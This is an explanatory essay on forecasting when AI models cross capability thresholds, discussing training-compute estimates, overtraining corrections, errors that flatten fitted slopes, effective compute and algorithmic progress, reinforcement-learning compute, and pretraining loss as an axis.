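OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, unlike every earlier GPT model, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search. The article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, only which of the two models probably used more compute.

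This happened because OpenAI changed how it spent its compute. Most language models had received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Then developers found reasoning techniques that made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data, and more time than competition allowed.

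On a plot against training compute, GPT-5 would lie above GPT-4.5 and to its left. A line through these two points alone would slope downwards, but that would not show that more compute reduces capability. In a longer series, the pair lowers the fitted slope and increases the scatter. Grok 4, by contrast, had the largest known training run, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

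The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the large model's compute. The forecaster has to apply one definition to every model, because switching definitions partway through the series would look like a change in the trend.

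Epoch AI's article also reports that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The models with the most compute often did not have the best scores. Many points in a frontier trend for this period therefore fall in a narrow range of compute, where small errors in the estimates can put models in the wrong order.

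### Handling the gaps

The simplest way to deal with a model without a compute figure is to leave it out. A forecaster can do this without noticing, because the interactive chart of Epoch AI's database shows only models with an estimate. A stricter forecaster might keep only figures that developers reported or that can be calculated from parameters and data. Of the 33 models in the list above, eight would remain. Most of these are older or have open weights, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Small models are also left out more often because, as Epoch AI notes, developers are less likely to document them publicly.

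Leaving models out biases the slope if the missing models score unusually well or badly for their compute, but not if the chance of having a figure depends only on how much compute a model used. Here the missing models probably score well for their compute, because o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all reasoning models. A line fitted without them would be too low, so it would overestimate the compute needed to reach any capability threshold. Its slope may be too steep or too shallow, depending on where the missing models belong on the compute axis.

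Filling each gap with a best estimate keeps the recent models in the series, but the regression then treats a guess as a measurement. The worst guesses are those based on benchmark scores. The estimator has assumed a relationship between scores and compute, so plotting scores against the estimated compute partly reproduces that assumption and makes the fit look better than it is. Epoch AI advises against using such figures in any analysis of benchmarks and compute. The problem remains for a dangerous-capability test that wasn't used in the estimate, because scores on the two kinds of test tend to rise together. A forecaster might instead fill a gap from the usual growth of compute over time. The compute figures for those models are then calculated from their release dates, so the two axes will agree because of how the gaps were filled.

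A third option is to give each model a range of training compute values. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a mirror of Epoch AI's database, has fields for a lower bound, an upper bound and the estimation method, so ranges are available for some models. The forecaster draws a value for each model from its range, fits the line, and repeats this many times. The results show how much the crossing level depends on the uncertain figures. But each draw adds random error to an estimate that already has some, so the slopes are too flat on average.

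The most thorough approach treats each model's true compute as an unknown and estimates it together with the slope. The range for each model's compute becomes a starting probability distribution, which the model's score and the rest of the data then refine. A legal disclosure that a model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP can serve as a lower bound. This method corrects the flattening by the right amount only if the assumed error sizes are right, and a reader will find it hard to tell from the result when they are wrong. A model whose compute is completely unknown still adds almost nothing to the estimate of the slope.

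An outside forecaster can best check the forecast by fitting the trend twice, first to the well-documented models alone and then to all the models with their uncertainty included. If the two fits give very different crossing levels, the forecast depends heavily on the missing data. A developer knows the training compute of its own models, so it can fit a trend to them without these corrections.

### The fit and the correction for overtraining

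Training compute varies by factors of thousands, so forecasters put its logarithm on the axis. For a time horizon *Y* and training compute *C*, the line is:

log *Y* = *a* + *b* × log *C*

With base-10 logarithms, *b* is the gain in log horizon for each tenfold increase in compute. At *b* = 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Unlike γ in the growth identity, *b* is fitted across models from different years, so it includes some of the algorithmic gain.

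Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. One reason is that a developer can use that compute to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that, for a given amount of compute, loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers go far beyond that ratio, which is called overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run. An overtrained model has used more compute than its loss required, so it appears too far to the right on the plot.

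The correction replaces a model's compute with the smaller amount that would have produced the same loss at the best ratio. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can reduce is a sum of two terms, one falling with the number of parameters and the other with the number of tokens, each as a power law. If both exponents are about 0.35, which is in the region of published fits, the correction is:

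equivalent compute = *C* × [(*r*^0.175 + *r*^−0.175) / 2]^−5.7

Here *r* is the model's ratio of tokens to parameters divided by the best ratio. When *r* is 1, the bracket is 1 and the compute figure stays the same. Llama 3.1 405B has about 39 tokens per parameter, so *r* is about 2 and the adjustment lowers its compute by only 4%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Its *r* is 94, and its equivalent compute is about a fifth of the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that Meta used.

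The correction can therefore change the slope considerably in a series that mixes small and large models. Between these two Llamas, the distance on the axis grows from 1.7 to 2.4 orders of magnitude, so a line through their scores becomes almost 30% flatter. For a series of very large models, the correction may be negligible. It requires both parameter and token counts, which closed developers withhold. Correcting only the open models would move them left and create a false difference between the two groups. The best ratio also appears to be higher for mixture-of-experts models, so applying 20 to them overcorrects. Finally, the correction concerns pretraining loss, which is only loosely connected to a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

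### How errors in compute flatten the slope

When compute estimates are too high for some models and too low for others, the points spread out horizontally while their scores stay the same, so the best-fitting line becomes flatter. Errors in the scores add vertical scatter, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it in one direction.

The size of the effect depends on two numbers. *S* is the standard deviation of the models' true log compute, and *E* is the standard deviation of the errors, both in orders of magnitude. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the scores, the expected result is:

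fitted slope = true slope × *S*² / (*S*² + *E*²)

With a spread of 0.5 and an error of 0.25, the fraction is 0.25 / 0.3125, so the slope shrinks by 20%. With a spread of 0.25 and the same error, it shrinks by half. More data does not correct this, because the estimate converges on the reduced slope rather than the true one.

You can convert Epoch AI's confidence labels into values of *E*. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, so an interval of a factor of 3 either way gives an *E* of 0.48 / 1.645 = 0.29 orders of magnitude.

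| Label of all models in the series | Error *E* | Share of slope left if *S* = 0.5 | Share of slope left if *S* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.29 | 75% | 92% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.61 | 40% | 73% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.91 | 23% | 55% |

Real errors are probably smaller than the labels allow, since "Confident" also covers figures that developers reported exactly. But the spread in compute can be smaller too. If a forecaster uses only leading models since GPT-4, and their compute is spread evenly over a factor of three, *S* is 0.14. Even if all the figures were "Confident", the fitted slope would be less than a fifth of the true slope.

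The flattening makes the forecast date too late, so precautions planned around it may not be ready in time. Going from o3's horizon to one working month is a 91-fold increase, or 1.96 orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grows by 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, and compute grows by 0.60, which gives a slope of 0.88. At that slope, the increase takes 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute, or 3.7 years if compute grows fourfold each year. If errors flatten the slope by 20%, the same increase appears to take 4.6 years, and if they halve it, 7.4 years.

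A forecaster who knows *S* and *E* can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by the surviving share, but this widens the interval. Including smaller and older models reduces the problem by increasing *S*, but it also brings in models built with very different methods. The formula does not apply to figures estimated from benchmarks, because their errors are related to the scores. It also does not apply to an error that all the figures share. If every estimate is twice the true value, for example, the line moves sideways and keeps its slope.

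### An early result

In 2025 a forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's 50% time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. The fitted log-log slope was 0.694, so a tenfold increase in training compute went with a roughly fivefold increase in task length. Compute explained 73% of the variation in log task length. Task length was more closely related to release date than to compute, which surprised the author.

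The result is less surprising because release dates contain little error and also track improvements in algorithms, which training compute misses. The post gives the example of Qwen2 72B, which used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks. Epoch AI also had no compute figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Claude 4 models, so the analysis left out several of the strongest models that METR had tested. A commenter added that METR's selection of frontier models weakens the relationship with compute, and that models of many sizes, each trained in the compute-optimal way, would probably show a closer one.

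Errors in compute may also explain part of the gap between the slope of 0.694 and the 0.88 implied by the date trend. They would have to flatten the slope by about 20% to explain all of it. But if compute grew fivefold a year rather than fourfold, the date trend implies a slope of only 0.76, and most of the gap disappears. The two analyses also used somewhat different models, so comparing them cannot show how much the errors flattened the slope.

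Fitting compute to task length and then inverting the line gives a rough upper limit on the slope of 0.694 / 0.73 = 0.95. If the true relationship is a straight line and the only problem is unrelated errors in both quantities, the true slope lies between 0.694 and 0.95, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by between five and nine. Differences in algorithms break that assumption because they tend to grow with compute, so the real uncertainty is wider.

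The author then used only GPT models and found a slope of 0.509, which means task length grows 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The fit was much closer, but it rested on four points. If compute grows fourfold a year, task length takes 4.7 years to rise 91-fold to one working month with the first slope and 6.4 years with the second. A commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both reasoning models, lie above the line through the earlier GPT models. The GPT-only line would therefore overestimate the compute such models need to reach a given task length. A figure for total training compute also leaves out how much of it went into reinforcement learning.

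## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Effective compute corrects the training-compute axis for algorithmic progress. For a training run of *C* FLOP in year *t*, the usual formula is:

effective compute = *C* × *g*^(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *t*₀ is the reference year and *g* is the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. Suppose *g* is 3 and the reference year is 2023. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then has an effective compute of 10²⁵ in 2023, 3 × 10²⁵ in 2024, 9 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2026. If *g* is 6, the 2026 figure is 2.2 × 10²⁷. Both values have support in the literature, and the choice between them changes a 2026 model's effective compute by a factor of eight. Raw compute growing fourfold a year would take a year and a half to increase by the same factor.

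*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to earlier work on image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For current models, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth rates of hardware efficiency, spending and algorithmic efficiency. It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it places at the lower end of public estimates.

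### A trigger for new tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities when the model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, so the policy used two of the axes, compute and time. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 3.5-fold each year, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months. On that trend, both triggers are met at about the same time, and the compute trigger matters mainly for a model well above the trend.

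The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February and amended in July, centres on Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models and safeguards, and on public roadmaps for its safety work. Its threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress concerns measured capabilities, but a footnote still uses effective compute to illustrate it. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold. A doubled rate fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold.

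### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

A researcher can hold the score fixed and ask how much less compute later models need to reach it, or hold compute fixed and ask how much higher later models score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two with a straight line:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* is the gain from more compute with the same methods, and *b* rises as methods improve. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the score at fixed compute rises by the same amount, and the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of *g* = exp(Δ*b* / *k*). When *k* is small, even a modest rise in *b* has the same effect as a large increase in compute.

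The usual historical figure for *g* is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it from the losses of 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard text datasets. They started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens grow exponentially with publication date. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pre-training and counts better training data as algorithmic progress.

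Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used benchmark scores to place 179 models on a single capability scale, the one that underlies the ECI. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among models at the capability frontier, so *g* is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a 4-fold gain per year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

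They also tried other designs on much the same data:

| Design | Yearly compute saving | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama families, models at the capability frontier | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *k* from Llama families, most efficient models of their time | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| *k* from all models together, capability frontier | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
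| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The direct comparison needs no fitted *k*, but it depends on only a few models at each level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that were one month of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or 244 million times. A second direct comparison, between models with similar compute, found a median rise of 0.4 capability units a year. At the average fitted *k*, that is equivalent to about 11 times the compute, so the two direct measures roughly agree at the median.

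*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites an even wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses different evidence, the falling price of running open models at a fixed score. It reports a gain of about 3 times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but that gain depends strongly on which score the researcher fixes.

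### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

One reason for the spread is that the estimates compare different models. The first model to reach a score is often inefficient, because its developer was focused on reaching the score rather than on efficiency. Later developers can aim for the same score with a small, cheap model. If a researcher compares the first model with the smallest later one, the later model is likely to be unusually efficient, so the difference between them is larger than the improvement in methods that all developers shared.

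Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated these effects for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, on its log compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. Moving from the first release period to the last raised them by 0.692, the same gain as using 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5, times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.4 each year.

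Catching up was much faster. In January 2023 a model reached 15% on the test, after correction for guessing, with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the data a major developer had matched that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold saving, and small developers had achieved savings of nearly 8,000-fold. Over the full 26 months, these savings average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The major developer was Nvidia, which made its model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining the result with the larger model as a teacher. For a model of that size, 10^21.4 FLOP covers only about 100 billion training tokens, so the figure can hardly include the compute used to train the larger model.

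Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and GPT-4.5's extra compute alone predicts a rise of 2.9. But that prediction uses an unofficial estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, more than five times the top of the range from Epoch AI's spending analysis. The same coefficient predicts a rise of 2.0 if GPT-4.5 used 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle figure from that analysis. Compute is still the largest contributor, and Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed all the models with unofficial estimates. But they left out reasoning models, whose introduction did the most to speed up the later trend.

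A forecaster needs the frontier rate to estimate when the first model will cross a capability threshold. The catch-up rate helps estimate the later date when actors with much less compute can train an equally capable model. *The Closing Window* focuses on this later date because dangerous training runs could then fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute applies the same factor to every training run in a given year, regardless of size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training modern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, alongside two older designs: transformers without the main later refinements, and LSTMs, which read text one token at a time.

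Most refinements each saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency of 21.7 times the LSTM's for the modern recipe, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain for small models was under 100 times. The trend of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly a decade, though they had warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large.

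Scale explains much of the difference. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted lines put the ratio in the hundreds at 2023 compute budgets. Increasing data and parameters together, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, also saves more compute in larger runs. This change and the switch to transformers together account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a log scale. The total gain is 3,360-fold by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

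The rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern transformer on more compute every year and invent nothing new. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because larger runs benefit more from the transformer, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from rising compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing.

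The total of 3,360 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and it is very sensitive to the assumed exponents. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction lowers the total to 485 or raises it to about 36,000, even when the lines still match the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two changes still account for most of the gain in both cases. The study covers innovations only through 2023 and does not test reinforcement learning or better data.

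It is less clear whether newer gains depend on scale. In the regressions of Mertens and colleagues, the effect of compute did not change significantly between 2022 and 2025, although it should have if new methods mainly helped large runs. But when they split the major developers' models by size, the coefficients imply shared progress of about 50 times for the larger half and less than 2 times for the smaller half. That pattern would fit scale dependence, but it could also arise if errors in the compute figures of large closed models had flattened their slope of score against compute. A flatter slope makes the same gain in score look like a larger reduction in the compute needed.

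*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single factor is the wrong model but offers another reading of the history. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. With a fixed budget, they might instead look for ways to get more from small runs, and efficiency could keep improving.

### The calendar inside effective compute

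In logarithms, the formula for effective compute is:

log(effective compute) = log *C* + (*t* − *t*₀) × log *g*

The second term depends only on the date, so the adjustment to raw compute grows by log *g* each year. Two models from the same month get the same adjustment, even if one developer's methods are far better. If raw compute also grows steadily, log *C* rises linearly with time too, and plotting against effective compute gives the same graph as plotting against date, with different axis labels. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and *g* is 3.5, each year adds 1.15 orders of magnitude to the axis.

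If the forecaster uses the same *g* to calculate the crossing level and to convert it to a date, the result matches the date trend's, whatever the value of *g*. Using a different growth rate for the conversion changes the date without any new evidence about AI. The earlier crossing level for one working month, 17,000 times o3's effective compute, was calculated with a *g* of 3.5, which gives 3.7 years. Converting it with the tenfold annual growth rate from *From AGI to ASI* gives 4.2 years, and converting it with a *g* of 6 and fourfold growth in compute gives 3.1 years.

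A forecaster might hope to avoid assuming *g* by estimating it from the same series:

score = *a* + γ × log *C* + δ × *t*

The estimate of log *g* is δ / γ. But if compute rises with date, many pairs of γ and δ fit almost equally well (collinearity). Only models that used more or less compute than was usual for their date can separate the two coefficients. For example, suppose models are evenly spaced over three years, their compute grows fourfold a year, and a typical model is off that trend by a factor of 1.5. The correlation between date and log compute is then about 0.95, and the standard error of γ is three times what it would be if date and log compute were uncorrelated.

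Errors in the compute figures bias this regression more than they would a plot against compute alone, because they are large relative to the small variation in compute that remains after accounting for release date. The errors shrink γ, and the date term absorbs the lost effect of compute, which inflates the estimate of *g*. If the true *g* is 3.5 and a typical compute estimate is off by a factor of 1.26, the estimate will tend towards about 8. With errors as large as Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows, it will tend towards a figure in the thousands.

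Leaving the date out causes the opposite error, because the fit then attributes gains from better algorithms to compute, which makes *k* too large and *g* too small. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 2.7 times a year without a date term and 20 times a year with one. They warn of bias in the first estimate and collinearity in the second.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with the best algorithms also train on the most data, a regression gives the data credit for the algorithms and understates progress. If good algorithms let a developer get by with less data, it overstates progress. The bias in the estimated effect of data is:

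estimated effect = true effect × (1 + covariance / leftover variance)

The covariance is between log data size and the part of algorithm quality that the date does not capture. The leftover variance is the variation in log data size after removing its trend over time, so the same covariance biases the estimate more when log data size follows the date more closely. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and at 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

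Experiments with fixed algorithms give an exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, their yearly rate of algorithmic progress would be nine times too high in log terms, so a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to 1.1 times. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways.

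### Data that can separate the two

Comparing models of different sizes from the same year and with the same training recipe, such as those in each Llama family, isolates the effect of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only three such families, all from one company, and their slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Adding more families would narrow the range for *g* more than adding more record-setting models. Families in which the smaller models were distilled from a large one are less useful, because the smaller models' compute figures leave out the compute used to train the large model.

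Developers can isolate the effect of better algorithms by rerunning old training recipes on current hardware. They can train models of several sizes with an old recipe and a new one, plot the scores against training compute, and draw a line through each set. The horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain, calculated without release dates. If the distance grows with compute, the gain depends on scale. Developers could also skip *g* and plot models against a direct measurement such as pretraining loss.

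These experiments are affordable mainly with small models, which fail nearly all the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, so researchers measure the efficiency gain on loss or on easier benchmarks. A forecaster who uses that gain to adjust a cyber trend has to assume that it is the same for hacking. But Mertens and colleagues found different gains even on two academic tests over the same period, 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro and 11 times on competition mathematics.

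## What post-training and inference compute add

Two models with the same pre-training compute can get very different scores if one had far more reinforcement learning, or if an evaluator lets one work longer on each task. On a plot against pre-training compute, both differences appear as unexplained vertical scatter. Effective compute counts them as better algorithms, and a plot against release date mixes them with every other cause of progress.

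### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that already succeeds some of the time, so the pre-trained model must occasionally solve at least a few of the problems. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pre-training as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which would bring the addition to about 10% on the same assumption. For Grok 4, xAI appears to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, based on a chart in its July 2025 launch video.

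| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in total from the row above | Distance moved on a log axis (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× | 0.04 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.82× | 0.26 |
| 1,000% | 11.0 | 5.5× | 0.74 |

Ord found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores by roughly the same amount. He guesses that a millionfold increase is equivalent to about a 100-fold increase in pre-training, which would make each tenfold increase equivalent to 100^(1/6), or about 2.2, times as much pre-training. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute gave developers that gain for 9% more total training compute, and going from 10% to 100% took 82% more. The next tenfold increase would take 5.5 times the total compute for the same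 gain, so at that point increasing pre-training is more efficient.

On a plot against total training compute, the trend is therefore nearly vertical at first and about 20 times flatter by the last step. A forecaster who fits a line to reasoning models from the period when post-training was a small share of total compute will underestimate the compute needed to cross the threshold. Ord's figures are rough because they rest on a few charts of mathematics scores, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of the most important one. But the flattening would appear with other figures too, because a tenfold increase in post-training compute raises the total much more once post-training is a large share of it.

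Public evidence about the current share is thin. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal spending on the two stages but were probably close. More recent evidence is indirect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to grade the results), but a count of environments cannot be converted into FLOP. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If every developer regularly published such figures, with reinforcement learning listed separately, outsiders would not have to guess its share.

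### Which stages a compute figure covers

How a compute figure was estimated usually shows which training stages it covers. The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token normally covers only pre-training, because published token counts refer to pre-training data. A figure calculated from chips and training time covers whichever stages the developer ran in that time. An estimate based on benchmark scores counts the gains from reinforcement learning as extra pre-training compute that the developer never used.

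Legal thresholds also differ in which compute they count. California's law counts reinforcement learning, while the EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to capture what makes reasoning models capable, since part of their capability comes from compute used after training.

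Even a developer that wants to report reinforcement learning compute has to choose what to count. The model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to write each token, and training uses about 6 more for each token the model learns from. Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then writes a trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them, this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9%. If the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts before training, the true addition is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but a developer that counts only the learning step will report 1.5 × 10²³.

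Leaving reinforcement learning out moves a model less than one might expect. If a developer spends equally on both stages, the omission shifts the point by 0.30 orders of magnitude, which is less than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's best confidence label allows. Adding the two stages together creates a bigger problem, because it treats a FLOP of each as equally useful. A forecaster who has both figures should give each its own slope:

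score = *a* + *b* × log(pre-training compute) + *d* × log(reinforcement learning compute)

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used for post-training. They can still plot the scores of finished models against pre-training compute and see how much of the variation it leaves unexplained.

### How well pre-training compute predicts the finished model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with thousands of open-weight models. For each level of pre-training compute *C*, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed, which they call the capability boundary. An S-shaped curve described it well:

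boundary = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + β × log₁₀ *C*)

Here *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *y*₀ + *L* is the ceiling, and σ is the logistic function. To check whether the curve is stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the old curve worked well for the new models, so pre-training compute alone predicted the best attainable score well even though post-training methods had changed. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models scored above the old curve too often, and the curve kept rising. An instruction-following test showed the same drift, but weaker.

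The gap between models before and after post-training follows a similar pattern. Pre-trained models were already fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

Pre-training compute is probably a better axis for some dangerous capabilities than for others. A test of knowledge about pathogens resembles MMLU-Pro. Hacking is more like the mathematics problems, so a line fitted to older models would overestimate the pre-training compute at which models cross a danger threshold. Zhang and colleagues did not test dangerous capabilities, so this is an inference from the type of task.

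Their data also suggest that forecasters should not use the scores of raw pre-trained models as a shortcut. When they ordered those models by compute, the next model up scored lower in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The figure for the post-trained boundary was 5% or 6%. Part of that difference is expected, because the boundary is a near-maximum over many models, which is smoother than a series of single scores.

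### Pretraining loss as an axis

Instead of the compute that went into pre-training, a forecaster can plot what came out of it, the pretraining loss. The developer runs the model on text that it has not seen, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. At a loss of 0.76, that probability is 47%.

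On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, progress in prediction is what to track. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. Someone at OpenAI, quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*, explains that the company knows this code is not public, so a model cannot do well on it by having memorised it.

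GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Under his proposal, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a developer would not cross the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

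Loss has several advantages as a horizontal axis. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so the forecaster does not have to estimate the efficiency gain *g*. A developer can measure it before post-training begins. Longer reasoning does not lower it, so it does not depend on a token budget. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts part of this case in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

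To estimate when a capability will cross a threshold from the loss at which it does so, we must also forecast when models will reach that loss. OpenAI's data show how uncertain this forecast can be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses, excluding the point for an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.7 years at the older rate and five months at the newer one.

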